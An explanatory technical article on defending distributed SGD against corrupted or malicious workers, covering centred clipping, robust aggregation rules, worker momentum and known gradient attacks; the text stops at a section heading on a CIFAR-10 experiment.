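# Centred clipping and error feedback in distributed SGD with corrupted workers

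## What happens when some workers in distributed training send corrupted updates?

Distributed stochastic gradient descent (distributed SGD) is the usual way to train a machine-learning model on more than one machine. Machines called workers each compute a correction to the model from their own share of the data, and a server combines the corrections and updates the model. The server normally averages them, which gives no protection against a worker that sends corrupted values, whether by accident or on purpose. Research on this problem is called Byzantine-robust learning, after the "Byzantine" failures of distributed computing, in which a faulty machine may do anything. Centred clipping is one defence, in which the server keeps a reference point and limits how far each worker can move the result away from it. Error feedback has nearly the same update formula, but its purpose is to undo the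 bias that clipping or compression causes.

### One round of training

Here, a model is a long list of numbers θ, called its parameters, and a loss that measures how badly it does on some data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the standard round. The server sends θ to all n workers. Worker i draws a random batch from its data, computes the gradient g_i on that batch and sends it back. The server averages the n gradients and takes a step of size η, the learning rate:

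θ ← θ − η · (1/n)(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n)

Then the next round begins. Each g_i is a noisy estimate because a batch is only a sample of the data. Averaging the g_i cancels much of this noise.

Now suppose worker n is corrupted, and let u be any vector whatever. If worker n sends

g_n = n·u − (g_1 + … + g_(n−1)),

the honest gradients cancel and the average is exactly u. Blanchard and colleagues proved the same for every weighted sum with non-zero weights, so reweighting the workers is no help unless the server already knows whose weight to set to zero. Adding honest workers is no help either. One bad machine among ten thousand is enough.

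This attack requires knowing the other workers' gradients, but a cruder one does not. A worker can shift the n workers' average by R/n by adding a vector of length R to its message, and R can be arbitrarily large.

### Where corrupted updates come from

Corrupted updates can come from ordinary hardware faults. Most hardware failures are easy to notice. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 405B, most of them due to faulty GPUs or memory. Silent data corruption, where a chip returns a wrong number without raising an error, is more worrying. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, report that Meta attributed six interruptions in a 54-day period to it, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

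Ma and colleagues trained identical models on a healthy node and on each of fifteen faulty nodes that a cloud provider had removed from service. In any single step, the error in the gradient was at most about 5% of the true gradient's length. Even so, the parameters drifted away from those of the model on the healthy node, and fine-tuning on some nodes produced loss spikes, some of which ruined the weights.

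In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped bits inside GPU matrix multiplications. Some faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, increased the gradient's length from about 2 to between 10² and 10¹⁹. They injected faults more often than real hardware produces them, so the experiment is useful for judging the size of the errors but not much use for judging their frequency.

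*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why corrupted gradients get so large. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^j), which is about four billion for j = 5. Small gradients have zeros in more of these positions, so a random flip tends to enlarge them.

Training code commonly clips the gradient to a fixed maximum length before taking a step. Clipping only after averaging limits the size of the step but does not correct its direction. If one enormous vector dominates the average, the clipped average still points in that vector's direction. Any limit on a single worker's influence has to be applied before the workers' messages are combined.

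Malicious updates become a practical concern when strangers can join a training run. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet with open participation. They rescaled each submitted update relative to the median length so that nobody could dominate the average by sending a very large one, and a validator scored updates by whether they lowered the loss. The Agora run, which used 330 contributor machines over 40 days, relied on a gatekeeper that verified each machine's software before admitting it. Federated learning, in which phones or hospitals train on data that never leave them, is also vulnerable to malicious updates, and the server cannot inspect the data behind a suspicious gradient.

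### The threat model

Researchers cover all of these causes with one worst-case assumption. Of the n workers, f are Byzantine (a fraction δ = f/n), and the server does not know which ones. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) assume that Byzantine workers can send any vector and see everything the honest workers compute, but that the set of Byzantine workers stays fixed for the whole run. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that these workers know the server's aggregation rule and can coordinate.

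The share of corrupted workers must stay below one half. Otherwise, they could send updates consistent with training on a different problem, and the server would have no basis for preferring the honest workers' updates.

A guarantee against Byzantine workers also covers every weaker fault, such as a flipped bit, but the method that does best against Byzantine workers may not do best against weaker faults. In data poisoning, for instance, the bad workers follow the protocol and corrupt only their training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) proves that for convex losses, Byzantine workers can hurt performance on unseen data strictly more than poisoned ones can.

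In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten networked machines one handwritten digit class each and flipped the labels on one machine. On one of their two network layouts, a plain weighted mean, supposedly defenceless against corrupted workers, classified more accurately than five robust rules, including centred clipping. So a rule that worst-case theory shows to be safe against any corruption is not necessarily the most accurate when the only corruption is mislabelled data.

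The assumption also has gaps:

- **A corrupt server.** Blanchard and colleagues take the server to be reliable and suggest replicating it where that is in doubt. A server that follows the protocol but reads private data out of the gradients is a separate problem.
- **One party posing as many workers.** This is a Sybil attack, and it can turn a minority into a majority. Karimireddy and colleagues leave it to advance registration of participants.
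- **Backdoors.** A backdoored model misbehaves only on inputs with a chosen trigger and otherwise looks fine. A bound on the distance from the honest average does not rule that out, since a small but well-aimed deviation may be enough.
- **Messages other than gradients.** In pipeline-parallel training each machine holds only some of the model's layers. A saboteur there can corrupt the intermediate values that pass between machines, as *SENTINEL* (2026) points out, before any averaging takes place.

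The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) likewise lists Sybil attacks and compromised servers as classes of their own.

### Alternatives to the average

An aggregation rule is the function F by which the server turns n received vectors x_1, …, x_n into one update. Four rules recur as standards of comparison:

- **Coordinate-wise median:** for each parameter separately, take the median of the n numbers.
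- **Trimmed mean:** for each parameter separately, drop the f largest and f smallest numbers and average the rest.
- **Krum:** score each received vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and return the vector with the lowest score.
- **Geometric median:** return the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the received vectors. It need not be one of them.

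Krum scores each received vector using only its near neighbours because two colluding workers can defeat the simpler rule of picking the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the overall mean far from the honest group. The other sends a vector at that displaced mean. Since the mean minimises the total squared distance, the server picks the second worker's vector. Leaving the most distant vectors out of each score stops the first worker from influencing the choice this way.

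All four rules use only the current round's updates, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that such memoryless rules can fail over many rounds. Median-type rules can also miss the mean of the workers' updates even when no worker is corrupted.

### What a good rule must deliver

Statisticians have long compared estimators by their breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move the result arbitrarily far. It is 1/n for the mean of n values and roughly one half for the median (Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues, 2024, *SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient*). A high breakdown point is not enough to make a rule useful, since a rule that always returned the zero vector would never break down but could not train a model. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore also require accuracy.

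Write x̄ for the average of the honest vectors, which is what the server would compute if it knew whom to trust. Suppose the honest vectors are independent random draws, and any two of them lie within mean squared distance ρ² of each other: E‖x_i − x_j‖² ≤ ρ². A rule is robust in their sense if, for every corrupted share δ up to some maximum δ_max,

E‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄‖² ≤ c·δ·ρ²

for a constant c. With no corrupted workers, the rule must return the honest average exactly. It must do the same when the honest vectors all coincide, because then any disagreement exposes a corrupted worker. Between these extremes the permitted error grows in proportion to both δ and ρ².

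Karimireddy and colleagues adapt a standard result from robust statistics to show that, for some honest distributions, every rule has an error of at least order δρ², however many workers there are, so no fundamentally better guarantee is possible. This is because, when a share δ of the vectors looks unusual, the server cannot distinguish forgeries from rare but genuine values. Beyond δ = 1/2, the error can be infinite.

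The second definition drops probability altogether. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, require a bound for every possible list of vectors and every subset S of n − f of them:

‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ ν · (1/|S|) Σ_(i in S) ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average over S. In words, the squared error is at most ν times the variance within S. Since any S might be the honest group, the rule has to be close to all of their averages at once. Allouah and colleagues call the coefficient κ; Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, write ν, and smaller is better.

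No rule can have ν below f/(n − 2f), as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose n − f vectors are at 0 and f vectors are at 1. If the honest group is the n − f zeros, its variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest group could also be the f ones and n − 2f of the zeros, which have average f/(n − f) and variance f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The rule's squared error divided by this variance is then f/(n − 2f). With 20 workers, this lower bound is 0.125 for two corrupted workers and 4.5 for nine.

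A rule that meets the second definition with ν proportional to f/n also meets the first, because under the first definition's assumptions the expected variance of the honest vectors is at most ρ²/2. The trimmed mean has a coefficient of that order when f is bounded away from n/2. In Allouah and colleagues' analysis, the coefficients of Krum and both medians do not approach zero as the corrupted share does. Krum has this problem because it returns a single worker's vector even when every worker is honest, so it loses the benefit of averaging.

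Most published values of ν are upper bounds from proofs, so the true coefficient may be smaller. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define the coefficient as the smallest constant that works and show that earlier bounds for Krum were loose. They also prove a lower bound for Krum. When two of 20 workers are corrupted, its coefficient is at least 1, which is eight times the floor.

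### Why honest workers disagree

Both definitions measure the error against the spread of the honest vectors, and that spread has two sources. Gradient noise, with variance σ², comes from computing on a random batch instead of all of a worker's data. Heterogeneity, ζ², is the spread between the workers' true gradients, which differ because their data differ. Write L_i for worker i's loss over all its data and ∇L_i for its true gradient. If the noise is independent between workers, then for two honest workers i and j

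E‖g_i − g_j‖² = σ_i² + σ_j² + ‖∇L_i − ∇L_j‖²,

where σ_i² and σ_j² are their noise variances, each at most σ².

Noise and heterogeneity look alike to the server in a single round but behave differently over a whole run. Noise is new each round, so a worker can reduce it with larger batches or by sending a running average of its past gradients (worker momentum). Averaging does not remove heterogeneity. If ten hospitals train a model together and one treats only children, its gradients will differ from the other nine hospitals' every round, much like those of a worker that persistently sends corrupted updates.

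For robust training with worker momentum, Allouah and colleagues bound the expected squared length of the final gradient, which would be zero at a minimum of the honest loss. The part of the bound due to σ shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds, but the part due to heterogeneity is proportional to νζ² and does not shrink as T grows. Some error from heterogeneity is unavoidable, since no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)·ζ². A corrupted minority can therefore do some permanent damage when the honest workers' data differ, but when they draw on the same data, it can slow training without necessarily spoiling the final model.

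## How does centred clipping combine the workers' messages?

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed centred clipping as a replacement for the average. Write x_i for the message from worker i, which may be a gradient or the worker's momentum. The centre v is the reference point that the server remembers, and the clipping radius τ is a positive number fixed in advance. In each round the server does the following:

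1. Set v to the previous round's aggregate.
2. Compute each worker's deviation from the centre, x_i − v.
3. Shorten every deviation longer than τ to length τ, keeping its direction. In symbols, clip_τ(z) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖).
4. Average the n clipped deviations and add the result to v.
5. Go back to line 2 with the new v if another step is wanted. Otherwise output v.

One pass through lines 2 to 4 is a step, and it fits in one formula:

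v ← v + (1/n) Σ clip_τ(x_i − v)

The server then updates the model with v, as it would with an average, and keeps v as the next round's centre. The first round has no previous aggregate, so the server needs a different initial centre, such as zero.

If every message lies within τ of the centre, the centre cancels out of the formula and the step returns the plain average.

### An example with five workers

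Suppose each message is a single number. Four honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a corrupted worker sends 100. The honest mean is 1.0, but the plain mean of all five is 20.8. Let the centre be 0.8 and τ be 0.5.

| Message | Deviation from 0.8 | Clipped | Deviation from 1.06 | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
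| 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 99.2 | 0.5 | 98.94 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | **0.26** | | **0.052** |

One step gives 0.8 + 0.26 = 1.06, and a second gives 1.06 + 0.052 = 1.112. Further steps change the result less and less.

The corrupted worker adds at most τ to a sum that the server divides by n, so it can move one step by at most τ/n, which is 0.1 here. If it had sent 0.8, a deviation of zero, the first step would have given 0.96. Its message can put the result anywhere from 0.86 to 1.06, and sending a billion has the same effect as sending 100. With f corrupted workers, the limit is fτ/n, or δτ, in any direction they choose, as Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) note in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*.

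Small corruptions also have small effects. *DP-BREM* (2023), which combines clipping with privacy protection, proves that changing a message changes its clipped version by at most the same amount, and never by more than 2τ. A slightly wrong gradient from a faulty chip therefore does no more harm in a single step than it would in a plain average.

The second step in the example moved the result further from the honest mean. The centre started too low, and in the first step part of the corrupted worker's upward push corrected this. By the second step the centre was already above 1.0, so the push only added to the error.

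*Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a variant that discards any message beyond a set radius instead of shortening it. With a radius of 0.5, this variant would return 0.96 in the example, but the corrupted worker could send 1.3, just inside the radius, and make the result 1.06 again. Discarding also excludes honest workers with unusual data, whereas clipping still uses the direction of their messages.

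### What the radius trades off

A small τ cuts honest messages short, and the result then stays too close to the old centre. A large τ gives corrupted workers more room. The five-worker example shows both errors if the corrupted worker may send either 100 or −100:

| τ | Result after one step if it sends 100 | If it sends −100 | Larger distance from 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
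| 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.96 | −0.04 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 20.8 | −19.04 | 20.04 |

Gaucher and colleagues point out that centred clipping returns its starting point when the clipping threshold τ is near zero, and the plain average of the workers' messages when τ is unlimited.

Karimireddy and colleagues' proof makes the trade-off exact. A simplified version of the calculation goes as follows. Let D² be the mean squared distance between an honest message and the centre, E‖x_i − v‖². Clipping affects an honest message only if its distance d from the centre exceeds τ. It then removes a length of d − τ, which is less than d²/τ. The average loss per honest message is therefore at most D²/τ. Corrupted workers can add an error of up to δτ. Leaving aside constants and ordinary sampling noise, the squared error is at most about

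D⁴/τ² + δ²τ²

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at τ = D/√δ, where it comes to 2δD². In the example D² is 0.045 and δ is 0.2, so this formula gives a τ of about 0.47.

The best clipping radius therefore grows as the share of corrupted workers shrinks. When no workers are corrupted, the radius is infinite and the rule becomes the plain average, as the definition of robustness requires.

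The same calculation shows why the centre must lie near the honest mean. That definition allows a squared error of order δρ², where ρ² is the mean squared distance between two honest messages. The bound above is of order δD², where D² is the honest messages' variance, ρ²/2, plus the squared distance from the centre to their mean. If that distance is at most about ρ, D² and ρ² are of the same order and the rule is accurate enough. If the distance is 10ρ, the bound is about 200 times as large as with a centre at the honest mean.

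Clipping works less well around a poor centre, such as zero. With τ = 0.5, the server would shorten all four honest messages to 0.5, and the result could not exceed 0.5. The server would need τ = 1.1 to leave the honest messages intact, and the corrupted worker could then pull the result down to 0.58. With a centre of 0.8, τ = 0.3 is enough to leave them intact, and the corrupted worker can pull the result no lower than 0.90.

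In practice nobody knows the ideal radius, because it depends on the spread of the honest messages and the server cannot tell which messages are honest. Gaucher and colleagues propose a way to set the radius automatically, but most users choose a fixed value by trial and error.

A fixed clipping radius τ has a theoretical defect. If all four honest workers send exactly 1.0 and the centre is also 1.0, a robust rule should return 1.0, but with τ = 0.5 the corrupted worker can still move the result to 1.1. Only a radius that shrinks with the spread of the honest messages avoids this. Peng and colleagues prove a related result for machines that exchange messages without a server. If each machine uses its own vector as the centre, one step with any non-zero radius is not guaranteed to return the vector that most machines hold.

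Gorbunov and colleagues observed this trade-off when they trained an image classifier on 16 machines, seven of them corrupted. In normal training, the rule clipped almost no vectors with τ = 10 and nearly half with τ = 1. The larger radius was most sensitive to attacks with huge vectors, such as reversed gradients multiplied by 1,000. The smaller radius was most sensitive to an attack called "A Little Is Enough", in which the attackers hide a small, coordinated shift within the normal spread of the honest messages. With no attack, τ = 1 lowered the final accuracy by 0.6%, while τ = 10 did not lower it. Their system also detects and bans cheating machines, usually within about 150 training steps, so the attack results measure temporary damage.

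### One step or several

Karimireddy and colleagues take one clipping step per round by default. If the model changes little between rounds, the honest workers' gradients also change little, so the previous aggregate is already a good centre. They prove that a single step meets their definition of robustness if the centre's mean squared distance from the honest average is at most ρ² and the share of corrupted workers is small enough.

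If the centre starts far from the honest messages, one step is not enough, because no step can move v further than τ. In the five-worker example with the centre at 10, the server clips each honest deviation to −0.5 and the corrupted one to 0.5, so the first step only reaches 9.7. Getting close to the honest messages takes about thirty steps. A server that takes one step per round would still get there, since each round starts from the last round's result, but it would update the model with poor aggregates in the meantime.

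Karimireddy and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by trying every combination of three radii (0.1, 10 and 1,000) and three step counts (1, 3 and 5). They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 25 workers. They used the same attack setup as in their main experiments, with 11 corrupted workers for one attack and five for the others. They turned off worker momentum so that it could not mask the effect of a bad setting. Final accuracy was stable across all nine combinations, which they used to justify taking a single step. In the rest of their experiments, they normally set τ to 100.

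The result for τ = 1,000 is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these attacks do not use very long vectors. In the attack with 11 corrupted workers, each sends the honest average multiplied by −0.1. The plain average of all 25 messages is then (14 − 11 × 0.1)/25, or about 52%, of the honest average, so it is too short but still points in the right direction. Clipping at a radius of 1,000 may have had no effect here, and training could have succeeded anyway. The test shows that the radius hardly mattered against these attacks, but an attacker who knows that τ is 1,000 can send much longer vectors.

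*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022), which adapts the rule to networks without a server, later reported similar stability over a narrower range of radii. On a network of ten honest and two corrupted machines, performance under three attacks was similar for constant radii from 0.1 to 10. The paper still recommends adjusting the radius during training.

The evidence on the number of steps is mixed. Gorbunov and colleagues capped the steps at various values between 1 and 50, with τ = 1 and no attack. The result always settled within 50 steps, and stopping earlier lowered the final accuracy, more so with smaller caps. The radius probably explains the disagreement. Theirs clipped almost half of the vectors, so a single step could fall well short of the honest mean. With a radius as large as 100, the server clips few honest messages, if any, so one step includes them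 almost in full. One step is therefore a reasonable default with a large radius and a good centre, but not with a small radius. Some later users have been more cautious. *FedSECA* (2024), for example, kept τ at 100 but took three steps in its comparison of robust rules.

### Computing cost

In each step, the server computes n deviations and their lengths, then adds up the clipped results. The work is proportional to n·d, where d is the number of parameters. Krum computes the distance between every pair of messages, and Blanchard and colleagues give its running time as order n²(d + log n). With 1,000 workers, Krum computes 499,500 distances per round, compared with 1,000 for a step of centred clipping.

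The medians require less computation than Krum. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) reports that the coordinate-wise median takes order n·d computation on average and the geometric median nearly the same, so low computation is a reason to prefer centred clipping to Krum but not to a median.

Extra clipping steps add little time in large training runs. When Gorbunov and colleagues trained the language model ALBERT-large on 16 machines, a full training step took about 28.6 seconds. Ten clipping steps took 0.6 seconds on an eight-core processor and 0.06 seconds on a graphics card. Clipping converged in two or three steps at τ = 0.25 and in five to ten at τ = 0.125, and needed two to three times as many during an attack.

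Taking a single step also lets the server clip each message as it arrives, add it to a running total and discard it, whereas a second step needs all the messages again. Otsuka and colleagues use this in a method where the server updates the model after every message instead of waiting for the slowest worker.

### Why it suits secure aggregation

Gradients can reveal private data, so in federated learning the workers may not want the server to read their individual messages. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that give the server only the sum of their messages. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) observes that ordinary averaging needs only this sum. In the version that *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) describes, each worker adds a random vector, called a mask,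 to its message. The masks sum to zero, so they cancel when the server adds the masked messages.

Centred clipping works with secure aggregation because the server needs only the sum of the clipped deviations, whereas medians and Krum have to compare individual messages. The server can publish the centre v and the clipping radius τ, each worker can clip and mask its own deviation, and the server can then divide the total by n and add v. *Progressive-Resolution Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) has a protocol that computes this kind of sum, usually with the previous global model as the centre. Subtracting the centre also narrows the range of numbers that the encryption has to handle.

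Otsuka and colleagues prove that a sum of separately processed messages cannot be robust without outside information such as a centre. Suppose the server returned (1/n) Σ f(x_i), where f depends only on the message. Let all the honest workers send the same vector a, and let one corrupted worker send y. A robust rule must return a. If y = a, the server returns f(a), so f(a) = a. This holds for every a, so the rule is the plain average, which differs from a whenever y does.

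Secure aggregation makes clipping hard to enforce. The server cannot clip messages it cannot read, and a corrupted worker can skip the clipping and send a masked vector of any length. The protocol therefore has to check or perform the clipping on hidden data, which takes a lot of computation. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) notes that computing all the lengths in full would take on the order of n·d multiplications on hidden numbers. Its method estimates the lengths from much shorter, compressed versions of the messages.

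*Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) clips each entry of the deviation to between −τ and τ instead of limiting the deviation's overall length. This weakens the protection for a given τ, because a vector with d entries of size τ has length τ√d. In a model with a million parameters, a corrupted worker could push 1,000 times as far as under ordinary centred clipping.

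Extra steps also take more work in this setting, because after each one the server has to publish the new centre and the workers have to clip and mask their messages again.

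## Why does the defence need a memory of earlier rounds?

A robust rule limits what corrupted workers can do in one round, but training takes thousands of rounds. If the attackers push in the same direction every time, pushes too small to notice in any one round add up. Two attacks published in 2019 work this way. In response, Karimireddy and colleagues combined centred clipping with worker momentum, in which each worker keeps a running average of its past gradients.

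### Shifts that pass for noise

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, observed that existing defences treated each round separately and assumed that a harmful vector must lie far from the others. Batch noise spreads out the honest gradients, so the attackers can all send the same vector, about one standard deviation from the honest mean in every parameter. Some honest gradients will lie further out, so a rule that discards outliers may discard them and keep the attackers' vector. When all workers draw on the same kind of data, the attackers can estimate the honest mean and spread from their own gradients.

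Baruch and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, about a fifth of them corrupted. It reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. A shift of one standard deviation removed 66% of that accuracy with Krum, 45% with a version of the trimmed mean, and 28% with the plain average. The plain average did better because it diluted the shift to about a fifth of its size, whereas the full shift reaches the model when Krum picks a corrupted worker's vector.

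A rough calculation shows how the shifts add up. Suppose that, for one parameter, 20 honest workers send gradients whose noise has standard deviation σ, and five corrupted workers each send the honest mean plus σ. In a plain average, the noise moves the result by about 0.18σ per round in a random direction, and the attack moves it by 0.2σ, always in the same direction. The two are hard to tell apart in any one round. Over 100 rounds, the noise mostly cancels and adds up to about 1.8σ, while the attack adds up to 20σ. In a real run, the honest gradients oppose the attack more strongly as the model is displaced, and the model settles where the two cancel, away from the minimum.

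Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, checked that the damage comes from shifts accumulating over rounds. They reversed the sign of the shift every other round, which kept each hostile vector as far from the honest mean as before but made successive shifts cancel. A server using the trimmed mean then trained normally, although the standard attack defeats that defence. In the standard attack, successive shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The attackers get this consistency without extra effort because the spread of the honest gradients changes slowly during training.

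The other attack, inner-product manipulation, targets the direction of the aggregate. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, point out that a small step lowers the loss only if the aggregate has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. A bound on the aggregate's distance from the honest mean guarantees this only while the gradient is longer than the bound. Near a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the batch noise remains, so an error within the bound can reverse the step.

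In their example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1, and two corrupted workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1. An honest worker sent that value, and it is close to the honest mean, but it has the wrong sign.

Krum is vulnerable to a different version of the attack, in which every corrupted worker sends the same short vector pointing against the honest mean. The copies are each other's nearest neighbours, at distance zero, so they get low scores and Krum may select one. A plain average is harder to reverse this way. In the earlier example with 11 corrupted workers out of 25, the average became shorter but kept its direction.

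### The limit on methods that ignore identity

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that permutation-invariant methods cannot overcome attacks of this kind. A method is permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when the gradients are shuffled among the workers, even if the shuffle is different in each round. The medians, the trimmed mean and Krum are all permutation-invariant.

The theorem concerns strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at a rate of at least μ everywhere. For any permutation-invariant method, there is such a loss on which the method's final loss exceeds the minimum by at least order δσ²/μ in expectation, however many rounds it runs.

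The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the server but have different answers. The model has a single parameter θ.

- **Everyone is honest.** The loss is (μ/2)θ² − Gθ, with its minimum at θ = G/μ. A worker's gradient is usually μθ, but with a small probability p it is μθ − σ/√p. These rare values lower the average gradient by σ√p, so G = σ√p, and the variance is at most σ².
- **Some workers are corrupted.** The loss is (μ/2)θ², with its minimum at zero, and every honest gradient is exactly μθ. The corrupted workers forge the rare values, sending as many in each round as chance would have produced in the honest case.

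Karimireddy and colleagues set p = δ/6. The number of forgeries needed then rarely exceeds the number of corrupted workers, and with probability at least one half the attackers can keep up the imitation for the whole run. The server receives the same collection of numbers in both cases, so a method that ignores which worker sent each number arrives at the same θ. That θ is at least G/(2μ) from one of the two minima, so its excess loss in that case is at least G²/(8μ), or δσ²/(48μ).

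A server that tracks which worker sent each value across rounds can tell the cases apart. If everyone is honest, each worker sends a rare value sooner or later, but if some are corrupted, the rare values only ever come from the same f workers.

Memory avoids the lower bound only if the set of corrupted workers stays fixed. If the attackers could control different workers in each round, they could spread the forgeries across all workers, and the lower bound would then apply to every method, with or without memory. Xie and colleagues' threat model allows the corrupted workers to change between rounds, so a defence based on worker histories covers a narrower threat than their model does.

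The theorem also requires enough corrupted workers for the imitation to succeed, namely δn ≥ 4(1 + log t) for a run of t rounds. For 10,000 rounds that is at least 41 corrupted workers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the 25-worker experiments common in this field. The evidence that memoryless rules fail at that scale comes from the attacks instead. The bound is proportional to σ², so larger batches reduce it but require more computation in every round.

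### Why the centre is not enough

Centred clipping already has a memory, since its centre is the previous round's aggregate. But if the workers send plain gradients, the method is still permutation-invariant. Shuffling the first round's messages among the workers doesn't change the aggregate, so the second round starts from the same centre, and the same holds in every later round. The centre therefore summarises the group's messages without recording which worker sent which.

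The same goes for momentum that the server applies after combining the workers' messages. It smooths the updates, but the combined message no longer contains information about which worker sent what.

Karimireddy and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. When they ran the "a little is enough" attack against memoryless rules and centred clipping on CIFAR-10, all of them lost a significant amount of accuracy.

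### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, each worker keeps a vector m_i. In every round it computes a gradient g_i, updates

m_i ← (1 − β)g_i + βm_i

and sends m_i to the server in place of g_i. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the worker forgets. The latest gradient has weight 1 − β, the one before it (1 − β)β, the one before that (1 − β)β², and so on.

Suppose that the model's parameters stay fixed, so that the true gradient is the same in every round and only the noise varies. Independent noise adds in variance, so after many rounds the noise variance of m_i is

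σ²(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β).

A constant shift s behaves differently. The weights add up to 1, so averaging returns

s(1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = s.

| β | Share of noise variance left | A shift of σ, in standard deviations of the new noise | Average age of the gradients, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 4.4 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 14.1 | 99 |

At β = 0.9, momentum reduces the noise as much as a batch 19 times as large would, but without computing any extra gradients.

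A corrupted worker can still send any vector, without computing a momentum. But if it keeps its shift at σ, it now lies 4.4 standard deviations from the honest mean, where a robust rule can limit its effect. If it reduces the shift to match the new spread, it does less harm per round. In Xie and colleagues' example, shrinking the honest deviations by the same factor of 4.4 gives honest messages of about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The median of all five messages is then 0.05, which has the right sign, although the corrupted workers still send −4 and −2.

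The lower bound does not apply to the method because shuffling the gradients between workers would change their momenta. The server does not need to store any worker's history because each honest worker keeps its own, so centred clipping remains compatible with secure aggregation.

Momentum makes the shift easier to see but does not remove it, so the server still needs a robust rule. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) tested momentum and robust rules separately and together in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, and found that some attacks succeeded when either was missing. On CIFAR-10, for example, a rule based on the lengths of the messages did as badly with β = 0.99 as with no momentum.

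A fixed β also leaves some noise for attackers to exploit. Karimireddy and colleagues' convergence proof uses a β closer to 1 and a smaller learning rate for longer planned runs, so the spread among the vectors honest workers send tends to zero as the planned length grows. The proof holds for any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness, including centred clipping.

The disadvantage of a long memory is that it includes gradients computed on earlier versions of the model. Farhadkhani and colleagues separate two errors: the distance of each honest momentum from the honest average, and the distance of that average from the current true gradient. Raising β reduces the first error but increases the second. If the true gradient changed by a constant amount each round, the momentum would lag nine rounds behind at β = 0.9 and 99 rounds behind at β = 0.99. A lower learning rate makes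 this lag less harmful because the model changes less over those rounds.

Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, average each worker's momentum a second time. They prove that this roughly halves the remaining variance when β is close to 1. But it also roughly doubles the average age of the gradients. A single average that gives each new gradient half the weight would have about the same variance and age, so the lower variance alone is not a reason to average twice.

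Farhadkhani and colleagues credit the idea of worker momentum as a defence to El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, whose experiments showed that it helped several rules against both of the 2019 attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues gave a proof. The technique is still in use. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) adapts a newer training algorithm called Muon and has the server robustly combine the workers' momenta.

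A server can also use histories to exclude workers, as Safeguard, a method from the same period, does when their past behaviour looks suspicious. Karimireddy and colleagues compared it with centred clipping on ten workers, four of which sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. Safeguard's decisions rely on earlier steps, so it applied the enormous update once before removing the senders, and training never recovered. Centred clipping withstood the attack even without momentum. The attack was very crude and the test was run by the designers of centred clipping, but it shows that a server that tracks past behaviour still needs to limit the current message.

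### The CIFAR-10 experiment

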